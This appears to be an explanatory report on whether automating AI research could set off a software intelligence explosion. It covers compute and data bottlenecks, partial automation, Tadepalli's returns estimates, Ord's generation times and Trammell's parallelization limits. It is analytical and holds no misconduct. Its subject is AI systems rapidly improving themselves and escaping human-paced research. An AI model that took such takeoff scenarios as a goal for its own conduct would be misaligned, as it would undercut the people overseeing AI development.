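352 (transformer) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

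The two advances that depended on size account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a very small model, the gain from all the algorithms of the period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement chips typically made in ten years.

If most gains depend on scale, some of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who keeps the same algorithm and trains larger models each year. The algorithm seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with size, but it is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison there is no progress. A company with a fixed set of chips would not get the gains that come from growth alone.

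Such gains would also be harder to discover. An algorithm that will be a hundred times as efficient in a large model might look only slightly better in a small one, or even worse. This counts against Davidson's hope that AI researchers could manage with smaller experiments. But in their study, Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), thousands of times smaller than the largest models of 2023. They did this by testing several sizes and following the trend, and AI researchers could do the same.

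Extrapolating a trend that far is risky, though. The 352 figure depends heavily on how steeply the LSTM improves with size, and tuning the LSTM more carefully might have narrowed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better training data, and they stopped at 2023, before developers taught models to reason at length. The 22,000 they set out to explain is also 6.5 times their total of 3,360.

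### Nature or incentives

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models but offer two explanations for it. One is that good algorithms simply need a lot of compute. They illustrate this with an extreme case, in which *C* is the ability of an AI system, *A* the quality of its algorithms and *T* its training compute:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms help only while *A* is smaller than *T*. Once *A* reaches *T*, ability stays at *T*² until the company gets more chips, however good its researchers are. In the usual model, *C* = *A* × *T*, better algorithms always help.

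The other explanation is that researchers found algorithms that suit large models because their employers were building ever larger ones. A company that expects to have three times as much compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work best on a small budget. If its compute stopped growing, or if it told an AI workforce to get as much as possible from its existing chips, the search might turn to methods that make good use of small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic researchers, who have few chips, already do this to some extent.

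The 700-fold fall in the time it takes to train a model to GPT-2's level gives some support to the second explanation. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, yet developers kept finding faster ways to train a model like it. The evidence is indirect, because some of those methods may have come from companies working with far more compute. A better test would be to give research teams a fixed amount of compute for several years and see whether their progress slowed.

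The explanations lead to very different forecasts. If large-scale gains are a fact of nature, a software explosion on fixed chips would soon run out of useful improvements. If those gains reflect incentives, AI researchers could switch to a kind of research that companies have largely neglected, though past rates of progress would be a poor guide to how fast they would advance.

### Loops that bring in more chips

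Compute won't stay fixed for long in any case. When labour is plentiful and σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort is proportional to experimental compute. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022. At that rate, it would grow more than fivefold in the 17 months that software progress takes to become ten times as fast in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

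AI could make the stock of compute grow faster through two further loops. More capable AI systems earn more money, which pays for more chips, and these systems can also help engineers design better chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But so far, most of the money has come from investors who expect future profits, rather than from sales.

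*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds these loops into a model of the whole economy. In this model, growth accelerates without limit if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition for AI alone, in which the strengths of the loops must add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade out if it were the only loop, but adding a revenue loop with a strength of 0.4 would keep progress accelerating.

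In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating just 13% of tasks in every sector would push the economy past this threshold. Chip research matters most because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those in other fields. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services.

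The 13% figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between the tasks AI does and the tasks left to people, so neither can completely hold up the other. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks matter in reality, and find that explosive growth would then require AI to keep taking over new tasks quickly enough.

These loops are slower than the software loop because new chips have to wait for factories, data centres and electricity. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that accelerating it further would require dramatic changes in the economy. Local opposition also helped cancel at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

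Knowing that the threshold has been passed is therefore not enough to predict when explosive growth will arrive. Davidson and colleagues find that it could take many decades if the combined loops are only just strong enough. In their most striking simulation, which leaves out bottlenecks, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

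## Partial automation and how sharp the threshold would be

Most of the calculations so far start on the day AI takes over all of the research. Companies will hand the work over gradually, though, and AI was speeding up parts of it well before it could match a human researcher. If most of the acceleration comes while people and AI share the work, reaching human level will continue a speedup that is already under way. But if a few tasks that only people can do hold back everything else, most of the acceleration will come at the end, when AI can do those tasks too.

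### Mediocre before excellent

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. Before any AI system is excellent at improving AI, there will be systems that are mediocre at it. A mediocre system makes its developers a little faster, so its successor arrives a little sooner and helps them a little more. By the time AI matches human researchers, progress should already be much faster than it would have been without AI.

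Christiano called this a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with a sudden jump, since output takes more than twenty years to double at recent growth rates.

Tom Davidson's 2023 quantitative model of such a takeoff estimated about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. It projected significantly superhuman systems within another year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the model, compares this progression to the side of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is still very steep.

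Cunningham and colleagues think AI's contribution to research has been growing in roughly this way. They judge that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. That fits an early start, though they did not measure it.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile suggests a sharper threshold. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement eventually produces 10 in total, counting itself. If *k* is 0.99, it produces 100. Once *k* is above 1, the chain never ends. A small change in *k* near 1 can therefore change the outcome dramatically, even if AI's abilities improve smoothly.

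But near the threshold, the difference takes a long time to show. If *k* is 1.01, each round produces only 1% more improvements than the last, and the number per round takes about 70 rounds to double. AI research could cross a threshold that was sharp in theory without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky could be right about the eventual outcome while Christiano was right about what progress would look like from year to year, unless *k* rose quickly or the rounds were very short.

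### The last human tasks

The acceleration can start early only if mediocre AI speeds up research as a whole, not just parts of it. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and AI learns to do half of the work instantly. The project still takes five weeks, so the pace only doubles. If AI does 90% of the work, the project takes a week, and if it does 99%, the project takes most of a day. Automating the last few percent of the work can therefore speed up the project much more than automating the first half.

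Some AI researchers expect a threshold for this reason. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant described a "bootstrapping level" that depends on whether a model can evaluate its own answers. Past that level, human time would no longer be what the participant called a "massive binding constraint" on progress. Many interviewees expected AI to find it harder to come up with research ideas than to carry them out. Two expected AI to produce ideas easily but have difficulty telling good ones from bad.

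*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about the whole economy, considers whether slow automation could prevent explosive growth. The effects of automation would be spread over a long time only if some tasks were easy to automate and others took many orders of magnitude more computing power and data. The review ranks slow automation among the more compelling objections to explosive growth but concludes that the objection is unlikely to succeed. Automating the last tasks would remove the last bottlenecks, so full automation without explosive growth is hard to imagine.

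That conclusion is less certain for AI research on a fixed set of chips. Removing the last human bottleneck would speed up research, but progress would still slow afterwards if *r*, the returns to research effort, were below 1.

### A ceiling for each level of automation

Tadepalli calculates how much the remaining human tasks could hold research back. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share α of them, weighted by the human time they take. He combines the tasks with the same constant-elasticity formula that Whitfill and Wu used for labour and compute. Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. He assumes that σ is below 1, so no amount of work on some tasks can fully replace work on the others.

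To find the ceiling, suppose AI does an unlimited amount of work on every task it can do. The exponent ρ, which equals (σ − 1)/σ, is negative, so the terms for those tasks shrink to zero and only the human tasks are left. If *L* is the amount of human labour and people divide their time evenly, each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − α). Total research effort is then

[(1 − α) × (*L*/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = *L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

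If AI can do 90% of the work and σ is 0, the ceiling is 10 times what the people could do alone, entirely because they have ten times as long for each task they still do. If σ is 0.61, the ceiling is about 366 times, because the company can also make up for scarce human work with much more AI work. For example, it might test many more ideas instead of having its best researchers think longer about which ones to test.

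Nobody has measured σ for research tasks, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy. Similar models use values from 0.5 to 0.67, which would give a ceiling between 100 and about 1,070 at 90% automation.

Real companies also have a limited amount of AI labour. The table uses Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.61 to show research effort as a multiple of what the people could do alone. The column for 10,000 AI researchers per person corresponds to Chan and colleagues' twenty million AI researchers working alongside two thousand people.

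| Share of work AI can do | 100 AI researchers per person | 10,000 per person | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 315 | 366 |
| 99% | 101 | 7,800 | 134,000 |
| 100% | 101 | 10,001 | No limit |

The size of the AI workforce determines how abrupt the end of the process would be. With 100 AI researchers per person, automating the last tenth of the work raises research effort by only about half, and the final 1% adds almost nothing because by then the company is short of AI labour rather than human labour. With 10,000 per person, automating the last tenth multiplies research effort by more than 30. A company with a huge stock of chips would see a much steeper rise as AI approached full automation, but even that company's research effort would already have grown several hundredfold by the time 90% of the work was automated.

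### Why both ability and cost have to improve

The table treats the share of tasks AI can do and the size of the AI workforce as fixed, but progress in software increases both. Tadepalli adds two exponents to the growth equation to describe how quickly. When software quality rises by 1%, the share of work that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu), and the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of compute rises by η% (eta). With λ and β as before, progress on fixed chips keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

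Efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

Capability returns: λμ/[(1 − σ)β] > 1

The efficiency returns are the usual *r*, measured by the inference compute AI needs for work it can already do. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If AI keeps getting cheaper to run but never learns to do more than 90% of the work, research effort rises towards a ceiling of 366 times its original level. Ideas continue to get harder to find, so progress eventually slows, however many AI researchers the company can run. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which essential tasks that improve much more slowly than the rest take up a growing share of the cost and limit how fast the whole can improve.

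Suppose AI keeps learning new tasks but never gets cheaper to run. The same AI workforce is then spread across more kinds of work. That helps while people are the bottleneck, but a workforce of fixed size can't sustain the pace of progress as discoveries get harder.

AI doesn't have to automate research completely to meet these conditions. In Tadepalli's model, the human share of the work keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. At his central estimates, it falls by a factor of about 2.5 each time cumulative research effort doubles, for example from 10% to 4% and then to 1.6%. Each of these falls raises the ceiling about 11-fold, though a twofold rise would be enough to keep progress accelerating.

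In Tadepalli's analysis, the threshold for explosive growth depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks and how quickly it gets cheaper to run. Economists who developed the approach he uses had stressed full automation as the condition, and Eth and Davidson start their analysis from full automation. Like Tadepalli, Chan and colleagues conclude that tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances fast enough, though they describe the evidence as indirect.

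### Estimating the two returns

Tadepalli estimates the shrinking human share of AI research from the length of tasks, because nobody has published a complete list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its 50% time horizon and no longer ones. The time horizon on METR's tests has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the time people took on those tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. He counts only 46% of the growth in time horizons, because the rest came from training with more compute.

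The calculation uses growth rates in natural logarithms, so a rate of 0.69 a year means doubling every year. Time horizons grew at 1.93 a year and research staff at 0.86. The factor of 1.31 converts the growth rate of the time horizon into the rate at which the human share shrinks, and 0.39 is 1 − σ.

Capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

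The 0.92 means the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times, choosing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
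|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, so those draws produced a software intelligence explosion. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but didn't get cheaper to run fast enough. The reverse happened in 7%, and neither condition held in the remaining 7%.

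The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, because data this noisy can't support a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because the efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

The speed of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced no explosions, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth did.

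The figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models. Two others, from training language models and image-recognition systems, are close to 1. The fourth, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the gains that don't depend on a model's size, is only 0.09. Using the price-based estimate alone would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.36, while using the fourth alone would lower them to about 0.1.

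The capability returns look safer, but they depend on just 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour would change the 1.31 to 0.52 and lower the returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 would have almost the same effect. Either change alone would leave the returns above 1, but making both would lower them to about 0.5.

Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. A senior researcher might choose the next experiment in an afternoon, but that choice could be harder for AI than a week of programming. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, but choosing a research direction has neither. If judgement is one of the last things AI learns, the human share could stop shrinking even as time horizons keep growing.

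The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so an explosion that occurs in the model could still fail in reality for lack of chips. But Tadepalli acknowledges that it also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, because it treats doing a task better as doing it more efficiently.

### Growth spurts

Efficiency will probably improve unevenly, because AI will be better at improving some algorithms than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls.

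They give the example of a system that depends on two processes whose computing costs add up. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Suppose the processes start out equally expensive and AI can improve only the second. Making it ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, so the whole system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises that to 1.98, and no improvement can take it past 2. The feedback loop may sustain itself while AI is making the first of these gains, but it then weakens because the process AI can't improve accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost.

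A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, a perfect version would be only twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making trained models run faster, and less with new network designs, which take many resources to test.

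Cunningham and Manish Shetty have compared the same problem to picking apples. An AI system can reach every apple up to a certain height, and a large workforce of such systems soon picks them all. Adding more pickers doesn't help until a better system can reach higher. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people have often informally seen AI make rapid gains when it works on algorithms by itself, followed by sharply diminishing returns.

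If they are right, AI could pass human level on one part of research after another and set off a burst of progress each time. An early burst would not by itself be good evidence that an intelligence explosion had started, nor would the lull after it be good evidence that none was coming. An explosion depends on whether each burst helps AI improve the parts of research that limited the last one.

### Better at AI research than at other work

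The feedback loop requires AI to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. An AI system might become far better at making training code efficient without becoming much better at running a business or treating patients.

In their model, algorithmic progress accelerates if the total strength of the feedback is above 1. Progress in broad capabilities accelerates only if the feedback is still above 1 after subtracting any weakening in the link between algorithms and those capabilities. For example, if the feedback strength is 1.2 and each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens the link by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate while progress in broad capabilities slowed.

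Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. The distinction isn't sharp, because the skills that help with algorithms also help with mathematics, games and most programming. They suggest that AI might solve longstanding mathematical puzzles and discover new materials while making slow progress in messier fields.

An acceleration that starts in a narrow area might spread. An AI system working to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either discovery could quickly improve its abilities in many other fields. In that case, the economy might change little for some time after AI matched human researchers, and then change a great deal at once.

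### Limits on data

AI systems can produce much of their own training data for subjects in which a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how this works in mathematics. A model generates many problems and solutions, a program discards the wrong ones, and the rest become training data for the next model. Developers also build virtual environments in which a model practises a task repeatedly and earns points for good results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level this way in four hours.

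Progress is slower when mistakes do serious damage and the results take time to arrive. Self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because developers can't let them crash millions of times on real roads. Simulations help only if they resemble the real world closely enough. Sceptics argue that this is circular, because current models don't understand messy situations well enough to simulate them and won't until they have data from those situations.

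The supply of experts is also a bottleneck. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for leading AI companies. His company needs people skilled at attacking AI systems to build environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions, and he told Transformer that only a limited number are available to hire. He warned that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

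Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks that a lack of data would slow AI research itself as well as its applications. Much of what researchers know about coordinating large projects or running enormous computing clusters is not written down. Other useful data would have to come from studies nobody has done. Reed considers an extreme remedy for chip manufacturing, in which every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and narrates their work. He expects that this would take months and that the first attempt would fail, and he thinks many such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

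Davidson is more optimistic. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, using far less data than current AI systems need, and he expects automated researchers to find similarly efficient ways of learning. If an AI system could quickly learn law, video games and drug discovery from digital data, it would probably have learned how to learn. A small amount of real-world data might then be enough to check that the method worked elsewhere.

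The teenager shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers would find the method within months. People also have years of experience of the physical world before their first driving lesson. Still, a single advance in learning efficiency would weaken most of the objections about data, so a shortage of data could end much more suddenly than a shortage of chips.

AI companies also have a strong reason to collect the data they lack, and they already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), an economic model of how data and automation affect each other, shows how this incentive depends on whether tasks can substitute for one another. If they are hard to substitute, the tasks with little data hold back the rest, so investment goes to them and automation keeps spreading. If they are easy to substitute, investment can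 instead go to the tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation may never spread beyond those.

Investment can't always buy data quickly, though. A company can pay experts to write examples this month, but it has to wait ten years to see the ten-year results of a management decision made today. Chan and colleagues find that this constraint is much more severe in some fields than in others. Even within AI research, Cunningham and colleagues report disagreement about whether data will be a bottleneck. One study they cite argues that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data, while another writer attributes most of that progress to better data. The gains from filtering existing text may be largely a one-off, but AI systems could keep designing better practice environments for their successors.

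### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is now helping to improve itself but expects no takeoff. His *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which each model brings bigger improvements than the last and no friction slows the process. He expects enough friction that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

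The research that AI can automate is too narrow, which is one source of friction. An AI agent can run experiments until a model scores better on a single measure, but a better score doesn't always make the model more useful. The best researchers get many changes to work together without making anything else worse. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He remembers the excitement around AutoML when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022. The field tried to automate the design of AI models, but it never changed how he did his job.

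Each additional agent also helps less than the one before. A researcher can benefit a lot from three or four agents, and some people can manage thirty or forty, but few could think of three or four hundred useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem, so the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed for experiments would remain the final bottlenecks.

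He also points to company politics, since people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute. He thinks this will slow progress only slightly, but will make it unlikely that AI systems control an entire research programme by themselves.

Losses like these would delay an explosion but might not prevent one. If half of all AI research effort were wasted in every round, progress would be slower, but λ, β and the conditions for acceleration would stay the same. The losses could stop the acceleration only if they grew with the workforce or with the complexity of the models. Lambert believes they do, because more agents repeat more work and each new model is harder to improve than the last. In the growth equation, that means a lower λ or a higher β, but he doesn't estimate either.

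His case is strongest while people still supervise the work, and weaker if AI learns to choose experiments and combine their results as well as the best researchers. He still expects AI to become more than an assistant. He thinks that during a few years of lossy self-improvement, it could become able to replace most remote workers, which is what many people mean by human-level AI, without progress taking off.

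## How long one round of improvement takes

Lambert's frictions reduce how much each round of improvement achieves, but the pace also depends on how long a round lasts. AI researchers who find a better way to train models can't benefit from it themselves until their company has trained, tested and deployed a new model. Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the time each loop takes the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he argues that earlier models of such explosions neglected it, although it largely determines how explosive the growth can become.

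### What smooth equations leave out

The growth equation behind *r* has no generation time. In the equation, progress is continuous, and each improvement enlarges the research workforce immediately. This simplification is often harmless. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps, but the steps are often too short for people to notice.

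A single step in AI development, such as a training run, can take months. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last, so the ninth takes about 15 days. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Software quality would therefore double several times during a single three-month training run, and the equation assumes that the AI researchers benefit from each doubling immediately.

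For any *r* above 1, software quality, *A*, becomes infinite on a definite date, where its graph has a vertical asymptote.

Ord shows that some equations produce growth between exponential and the kind that reaches infinity in a finite time. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* × ln *A*, for example, *A* eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite on every date. Few continuous equations produce this pattern, but it is the normal kind of accelerating growth when improvement comes in rounds.

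### Three outcomes from the same first round

Suppose the first round takes three months and doubles an AI system's ability. With equal rounds, every later round takes three months and doubles ability. With growing gains, the rounds still take three months, but the second multiplies ability by 4, the third by 8, and so on. With shrinking rounds, each round still doubles ability but takes half as long as the last.

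| Rounds completed | Equal rounds | Growing gains | Shrinking rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold after 3 months | 2-fold after 3 months | 2-fold after 3 months |
| 2 | 4-fold after 6 months | 8-fold after 6 months | 4-fold after 4.5 months |
| 4 | 16-fold after 12 months | 1,024-fold after 12 months | 16-fold after 5.6 months |
| 10 | 1,024-fold after 30 months | 36 million billion-fold after 30 months | 1,024-fold, four hours before 6 months |

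If each three-month round doubles ability, growth is exponential, at 16-fold a year. If the gain instead grows from round to round, ability doubles about every nine days on average by the tenth round. However fast the gains grow, there is no vertical asymptote, because five years contain only 20 rounds and each multiplies ability by a finite number.

If the first round takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds finish within six months, because 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … adds up to 6. The tenth round takes about four hours and the twentieth takes 15 seconds. Ability would have an asymptote at six months even if each round added only the same small amount instead of doubling it. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument from computing speed had the same structure, with a first round of two years.

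Ord states the general rule as a theorem. If *T*ₙ is the length of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ is the ability it adds, growth reaches infinity by a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite

Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite

Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If round *n* takes 3/*n* months, the rounds keep getting shorter without limit, but a company still completes only about 30 in the first year and nearly 1,700 by the end of the second. If round *n* takes 3/*n*² months, infinitely many rounds take less than five months in total.

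*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a similar result for the growth equation itself. The paper adds a fixed delay, so that the research workforce depends on software quality some months ago, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on current quality. With this delay, software quality never becomes infinite in a finite time, however high *r* is. It can still grow extremely fast. If *r* is above 1, the total number of doublings eventually grows by a factor of about *r* with each delay. With an *r* of 1.39 and a three-month delay, the total eventually grows by about 39% every three months.

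### What the asymptote is meant to show

No real process reaches infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models thinks one will. The equation must stop being accurate before the date of the asymptote, but until it does, it may describe progress much better than an exponential would. For example, if software could improve a millionfold before it hit a limit, the curve might correctly predict the timing of most of that improvement.

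Some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If a system's accuracy on one kind of task reached 100%, the average time between its mistakes on that task would be infinite. Ord makes a similar point about time horizons, since a system could complete every routine computer task, however long, and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

He thinks a minimum time per round is a particularly likely reason for the curve to fail. Once rounds stop getting shorter, growth becomes exponential if each round keeps adding the same percentage. He finds it plausible that progress will start at its present pace, speed up as AI takes over the research and shortens the rounds, hold steady at a much higher pace, and finally level off.

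The steady pace could still be very fast. If rounds stopped getting shorter at one month and each doubled software quality, quality would rise about 4,000-fold a year. One doubling every four and a half months gives about a sixfold yearly gain.

### What keeps rounds from getting shorter

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant of the slow steps. Across 38 leading language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A longer run gets more computing out of the same chips, but it also commits the company to the methods and hardware it had at the start, so a competitor that starts later with better ones can finish with a better model.

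In a simple version of this trade-off, the longest run worth doing lasts one year divided by the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware, in natural logarithms. Epoch AI has algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year and chips delivering 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, which gives

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Based on the trend up to 2025, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the longest worthwhile length around 2027. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, that limit would fall to about a month, so companies would have a reason to shorten their runs during a software explosion.

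They couldn't shorten them indefinitely, because training has to happen partly in sequence. The network adjusts its numbers after each batch of text before it starts the next, and each batch passes through the network's layers in order. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) derives a minimum duration that no number of chips can reduce:

80 × *N* × *L* × *t* ÷ *b*

*N* is the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers, *t* the unavoidable delay at each step through a layer, and *b* the number of tokens in a batch. The formula assumes 20 tokens of training text per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters and 100 layers, a batch of 10 million tokens, and a delay of 10 to 100 microseconds, the minimum training time is between about two hours and a day.

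The minimum time for a training run is far below three months. But to cut a three-month run to a day on the same chips, a company would have to make training about 90 times as efficient and use the entire gain to shorten the run. Larger models also have a higher minimum unless developers can increase the batch size as the models grow.

Other parts of the loop take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds (the scaffold is the software that lets a model plan and use tools), while designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. Ord expects the very fast loops to run out of improvements quickly, because rewriting the scaffold doesn't change the model itself.

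Testing also takes time, and governments could make it take longer. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before a company uses a new model internally, or limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a rule would set a minimum generation time, even if the technology allowed a shorter one.

### When more researchers don't help

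Suppose an improvement takes ten experiments, each of which lasts a day and depends on the result of the one before. The work takes ten days whether a company has one AI researcher or twenty million. Extra researchers can pursue different ideas or look for a route that needs fewer experiments, but they can't run these ten at the same time.

The standard growth equation puts no limit on the pace of improvement, because doubling the number of researchers always raises the pace by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there must be a limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

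Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which is anything that lets people or machines divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that can test many factory layouts at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, either the supply of researchers or this technology limits useful research effort, whichever is scarcer.

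An *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but when *r* is above 1, the outcome now depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, an explosion follows as usual. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

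This also affects Ord's middle category. If every round takes the same amount of time, growth can outpace every exponential only if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. A workforce that kept growing but couldn't divide its work any further might not achieve these increasing gains.

Trammell expects automation to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, because copies of an AI researcher can easily share what they learn, but that number would still have a limit. He also points out that AI could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, such as by developing better research taste.

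Nobody has measured how much this limit applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination software raises that size.

### Cheaper training and repeated post-training

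A company can use better algorithms to train an equally capable model in less time instead of a better model in the same time. Tom Davidson estimates how much this would delay acceleration in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought. His central guess is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the length of training runs as well takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

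The extra doubling matters more when acceleration is fast. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the pace of progress doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software quality. Adding one doubling for retraining would increase the time to reach a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23.

Davidson's estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. He also built a simple model in which full automation arrives suddenly, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as today and training runs are still long. The table gives the time until software quality becomes infinite in this model.

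| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining doubles or triples the time in most of these cases but never stops the acceleration. The model can reach infinity only because it puts no limit on how fast training can get, an assumption Ord rejects. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't spread training across enough chips.

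A company can substantially improve a model several times without repeating its main training run, by using post-training, the further training a model gets after that run. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and relied on post-training alone for 18 months of gains.

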